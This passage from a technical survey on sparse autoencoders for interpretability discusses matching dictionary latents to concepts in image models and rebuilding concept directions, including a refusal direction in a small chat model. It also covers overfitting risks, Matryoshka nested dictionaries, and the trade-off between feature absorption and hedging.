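Klotz and colleagues trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, two models that turn an image into a vector. They took their labels from CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes such as belly pattern, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

An untrained dictionary with random weights also gets a higher matching score as its width grows, because there are more latents to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract its score, using the same matching procedure:

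$$\Delta\text{Match} = \overline{F_1}(\text{trained}) - \overline{F_1}(\text{untrained}).$$

Subtracting the untrained score can overcorrect. Suppose the best trained latent has an F1 of 0.60 at both a small and a large width, while the untrained score rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The corrected score then falls from 0.40 to 0.30, although the match is unchanged. A small decline in the corrected score at large widths is therefore weak evidence that the match got worse.

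Groups of up to three latents scored higher than single latents in all four types of dictionary and on both collections, but well below linear probes. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per group in a TopK dictionary, the groups for half of the bird attributes contained five or fewer.

In the JumpReLU dictionaries trained on CLIP's bird vectors, the group score rose as width increased from 256 to 4,096, while the single-latent score slowly fell. Splitting would produce this pattern, since the dictionary would still cover the attribute but divide it among more latents. The rising untrained score may explain part of the single-latent decline.

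### Images that differ in one attribute

A latent can match an attribute's labels by detecting something that often occurs with it. In one TopK dictionary of 2,048 latents, the latent matched to "sports ball" was most active on tennis scenes, including one without a visible ball. To find such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. The edit replaces one attribute with another in 2,933 bird pairs, for example a solid breast with a spotted one, and removes one kind of object in 2,534 COCO pairs.

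The test checks whether each matched group switches on or off as it should. Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the average change in the group for the added attribute, counting 1 when it switches on and −1 when it switches off, and let $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ be the same for the removed attribute. The score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

If the first group switches on in 40 percent of pairs and off in 5 percent, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.35. If the second group switches off in 30 percent and on in 10 percent, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.20, and the score is 0.55. For COCO, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to zero because nothing is added. Untrained dictionaries score close to zero, so this test needs no correction for width.

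Groups matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone also switched on or off, 12 percent of them in the COCO pairs and 21 percent in the bird pairs. One in five is a lot for a test meant to isolate a single attribute, though Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. Some of this switching may come from latents that several groups share, such as a "yellow" latent that belongs to both the "yellow head" and "yellow throat" groups.

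### Results by width

With CLIP, larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits:

| Dictionary | Width with the best group match, birds | Response to edits, birds | Response to edits, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls above about 1,024 |
| BatchTopK | 512 | Follows the match | Falls above about 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |
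| Matryoshka | 256 | Follows the match | Best at 2,048, but lower than the others overall |

Across all the dictionaries, the match and the response were positively correlated for birds. For COCO, the correlation was near zero with groups of latents and negative with single latents. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate widths offer the best trade-off. The best width also depends on the model, since with DINOv2 the losses at large widths were mostly smaller, and the Matryoshka dictionaries responded best to the bird edits at the largest widths.

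Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the harm from using wider dictionaries. All the dictionaries except JumpReLU had 32 latents active per image at every width, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that this limit becomes too tight as a dictionary grows. Klotz and colleagues varied the limit only at a width of 1,024, where 16 to 32 worked best overall. The bird collection may also be too small for wide dictionaries. On test images, the reconstruction error of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries rose with width, which is a sign of overfitting. The preference for moderate widths is therefore plausible for these image models, but a width of 512 or 1,024 is little guide to what would suit a language model.

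### Rebuilding the direction from decoder directions

For steering, it matters more that a group's decoder directions add up to the concept direction. The dictionary itself supplies one set of weights. Its reconstruction is a sum, so when the mean reconstruction without the concept is subtracted from the mean with it, the bias cancels:

$$\Delta\hat\mu = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\overline{z_i}^{\,(y=1)} - \overline{z_i}^{\,(y=0)}\Big)\, d_i .$$

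*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an online report on the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, applies this to the refusal direction, the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions. A dictionary trained on web text gave no sparse, interpretable reconstruction of the direction. The report concludes that this dictionary either lacks the relevant concepts or scatters them over many latents. A dictionary trained on chat data reconstructed the direction with a significantly higher cosine, even though it had fewer latents active on chat text (57 versus 75). These cosines come from the full reconstructions, so they measure how much of the direction a dictionary preserves, but not whether a few latents would be enough to reconstruct it.

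To find a small set, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, give each latent a weight $w_i$ and a gate $g_i$ that can close completely, and minimise

$$1 - \cos\Big(v,\; \sum_i g_i\, w_i\, d_i\Big) + \lambda \cdot (\text{expected share of open gates}).$$

The dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT, a model that takes both images and text, had about 32,000 latents. Each target $v$ was the difference between the means of two classes of image. A direction rebuilt from only 20 latents had most of $v$'s effect on how the model described a picture. Because the weights can be negative and each target involves two classes, some of the 20 latents may represent the class being removed.

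The dog example shows how the cosine rises as latents are added. Suppose "dog" has split into ten latents, one along each vector $a + b_i$. The best combination of $m$ of them gives them equal weights, and

$$\cos = \sqrt{\frac{1+1/10}{1+1/m}} .$$

| Latents combined | Cosine with $\Delta\mu$ | F1 if any active member counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
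| 5 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every member contains the shared dog direction, so this part adds up while the breed-specific parts average out. Three latents already give a cosine of 0.91, but together they are active on only three of the ten breeds. A rebuilt direction can therefore be good enough for steering even when the same latents would make a poor monitor. Using the rebuilt direction as a probe on the activation vector would detect all ten breeds in this example, but it wouldn't show that the latents detect the concept, because the probe doesn't use their activations.

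### The risk of overfitting

A larger group can also fit a direction unrelated to the concept. With 2,304 dimensions and 16,384 random decoder directions, the best single direction reaches a cosine of about 0.09 with a random target if its weight may be negative. By a similar calculation, the best 5 reach about 0.18, the best 20 about 0.31 and the best 100 more than 0.5. Dictionary width matters more for groups than for single latents, and the best 20 directions from a million would reach about 0.39. The right baseline for a group of 20 is therefore the cosine that the best 20 latents in the same dictionary reach with a random target.

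The labelled examples also introduce noise. In the split-half comparison described earlier, even the true difference of means would have a cosine of about 0.93 with an estimate from half the data. A combination that reaches 0.98 with this estimate must have fitted some of its noise. One safeguard is to choose the latents and weights using one half of the examples, then compute the cosine with the direction from the other half. If this cosine stops rising as latents are added, the extra latents are no longer improving the match.

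Groups chosen by their activity have the same problem. Fifty candidate latents form 19,600 possible groups of three, so a high F1 is much more likely to occur by chance than with single latents. Greedy matching examines only some of these groups, but the group it selects still needs to be tested on fresh data, preferably from another source. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for latents in Gemma 2 that detect whether a question is answerable, and found that they performed inconsistently on data from other domains.

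*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary of 192 latents to steer a small model that chooses actions. The directions were chosen without using the rewards or outcomes of the runs, which avoids picking a group because it happened to work. The paper cautions that a combination can be useful for steering without establishing that any one latent represents one meaningful concept.

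### Nested dictionaries

Matching a group accepts the split and works around it. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, is trained to keep the broad latent in the first place. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries of increasing width at once, each containing all the smaller ones. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of widths, the loss is

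$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the last term helps to prevent dead latents. Their main dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have widths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes all 65,536 activations, and BatchTopK keeps the largest.
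2. The decoder reconstructs $x$ from the first 2,048 latents alone, which gives the first error.
3. The decoder adds the contributions of the next 4,096 latents, which gives the second error, and continues in this way up to the full width.
4. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the sum of the five errors.

A latent among the first 2,048 takes part in all five reconstructions, while one of the last 34,816 takes part in only one. Suppose there are two levels, and the inner one has room for a single dog latent. The outer level adds ten latents for the breeds. On an input $a + b_i$, the squared errors are:

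| Inner dog latent | Error, inner level | Error, full width | Sum | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive, because the breed latent covers $a + b_i$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Along $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Along $\Delta\mu$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |

In an ordinary dictionary, only the error at full width counts, so training favors the split version. With nesting, the inner level can't use a breed latent from the outer level, so an inactive dog latent raises the inner error from 1 to 2. The dog latent therefore stays active unless using the second active latent elsewhere would reduce the loss more.

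### Effects on absorption and probing

At a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 40, the nested dictionary had a first-letter absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues trained both types on the same text in the same order, so the loss function is the most likely cause of the differences.

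They also show the effect in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent is active on "she", "girl" and female names. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent is inactive on "Lily", which has its own latent. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents also has a latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female names is still active on "Lily".

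In single-latent probing on 35 classification tasks, including sentiment and profession, the nested dictionaries also scored higher than ordinary BatchTopK at every L0 tested, and highest of all the types at low L0. Bussmann and colleagues then compared widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, averaging over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. As width grew, the nested dictionaries improved or held steady on almost all their measures, while the other types often got worse. They plot these results without listing the values, and the averages include measures other than single-latent probing.

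Nesting reduces reconstruction quality only slightly. At an L0 of 40, the nested dictionary explained 70 percent of the variance and the ordinary one 72 percent. Training with five levels took about 50 percent longer. Nesting showed no clear advantage in models trained on chess and Othello.

A nested dictionary also makes it easier to study width, because each latent keeps its place as later levels are added. The inner levels don't quite match separately trained BatchTopK dictionaries, which explained more variance at the same width and L0. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the inner levels with ordinary TopK dictionaries cut down to their most important latents, ranked by mean squared activation. The nested dictionaries reconstructed better at reduced sizes, but written descriptions predicted their latents' activity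 less accurately. Within the nested dictionary, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.74 for the innermost level and 0.57 for the full width, so the latents that must reconstruct the input without the later levels also seem the easiest to describe.

### Correlated concepts in the inner levels

The table for the dog example shows one problem with nesting, which is that the inner error is lowest when the dog latent points along $\Delta\mu$ and so includes a share of every breed. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues argue that this happens throughout the inner levels, because each one is in effect a narrow dictionary. In their view, nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging. As in the earlier examples, the effect is mild with ten equally common breeds and more serious when one child is very common.

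Hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative one. Chanin and colleagues therefore balance the two effects by multiplying each level's error by a weight $\beta_m$. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level made the effects nearly cancel.

Chanin and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with inner levels of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 and ten seeds per setting. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, did better on probing and splitting than equal weights or an ordinary dictionary, and absorption stayed low. Higher multiples did better on a test of removing unwanted correlations, but the researchers couldn't explain why. They also show that one set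 of weights can't always balance every concept, so the best setting for sentiment may not be the best for harmfulness.

Lowering the inner weights too far brings absorption back. Bussmann and colleagues tried weights proportional to the number of latents each level adds, which produced more absorption than equal weights. With their standard five levels, this rule would give the innermost level about 0.06 times the outermost level's weight, far below the 0.32 that worked for Chanin and colleagues.

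Level widths matter for rare concepts. In the earlier illustration, a dictionary needs about 100,000 live latents before it has a general latent for harmful requests, and about a million before it has latents for the ten topics. If the levels jump from 30,000 latents to several million, the general latent and the topic latents first appear in the same level, where nothing prevents the topic latents from replacing the general one. A level of a few hundred thousand latents would have room for the general latent but not for the topic latents, so it should help preserve the general one. For a concept as common as sentiment, that level would have to be much narrower, and hedging is worst in narrow levels.
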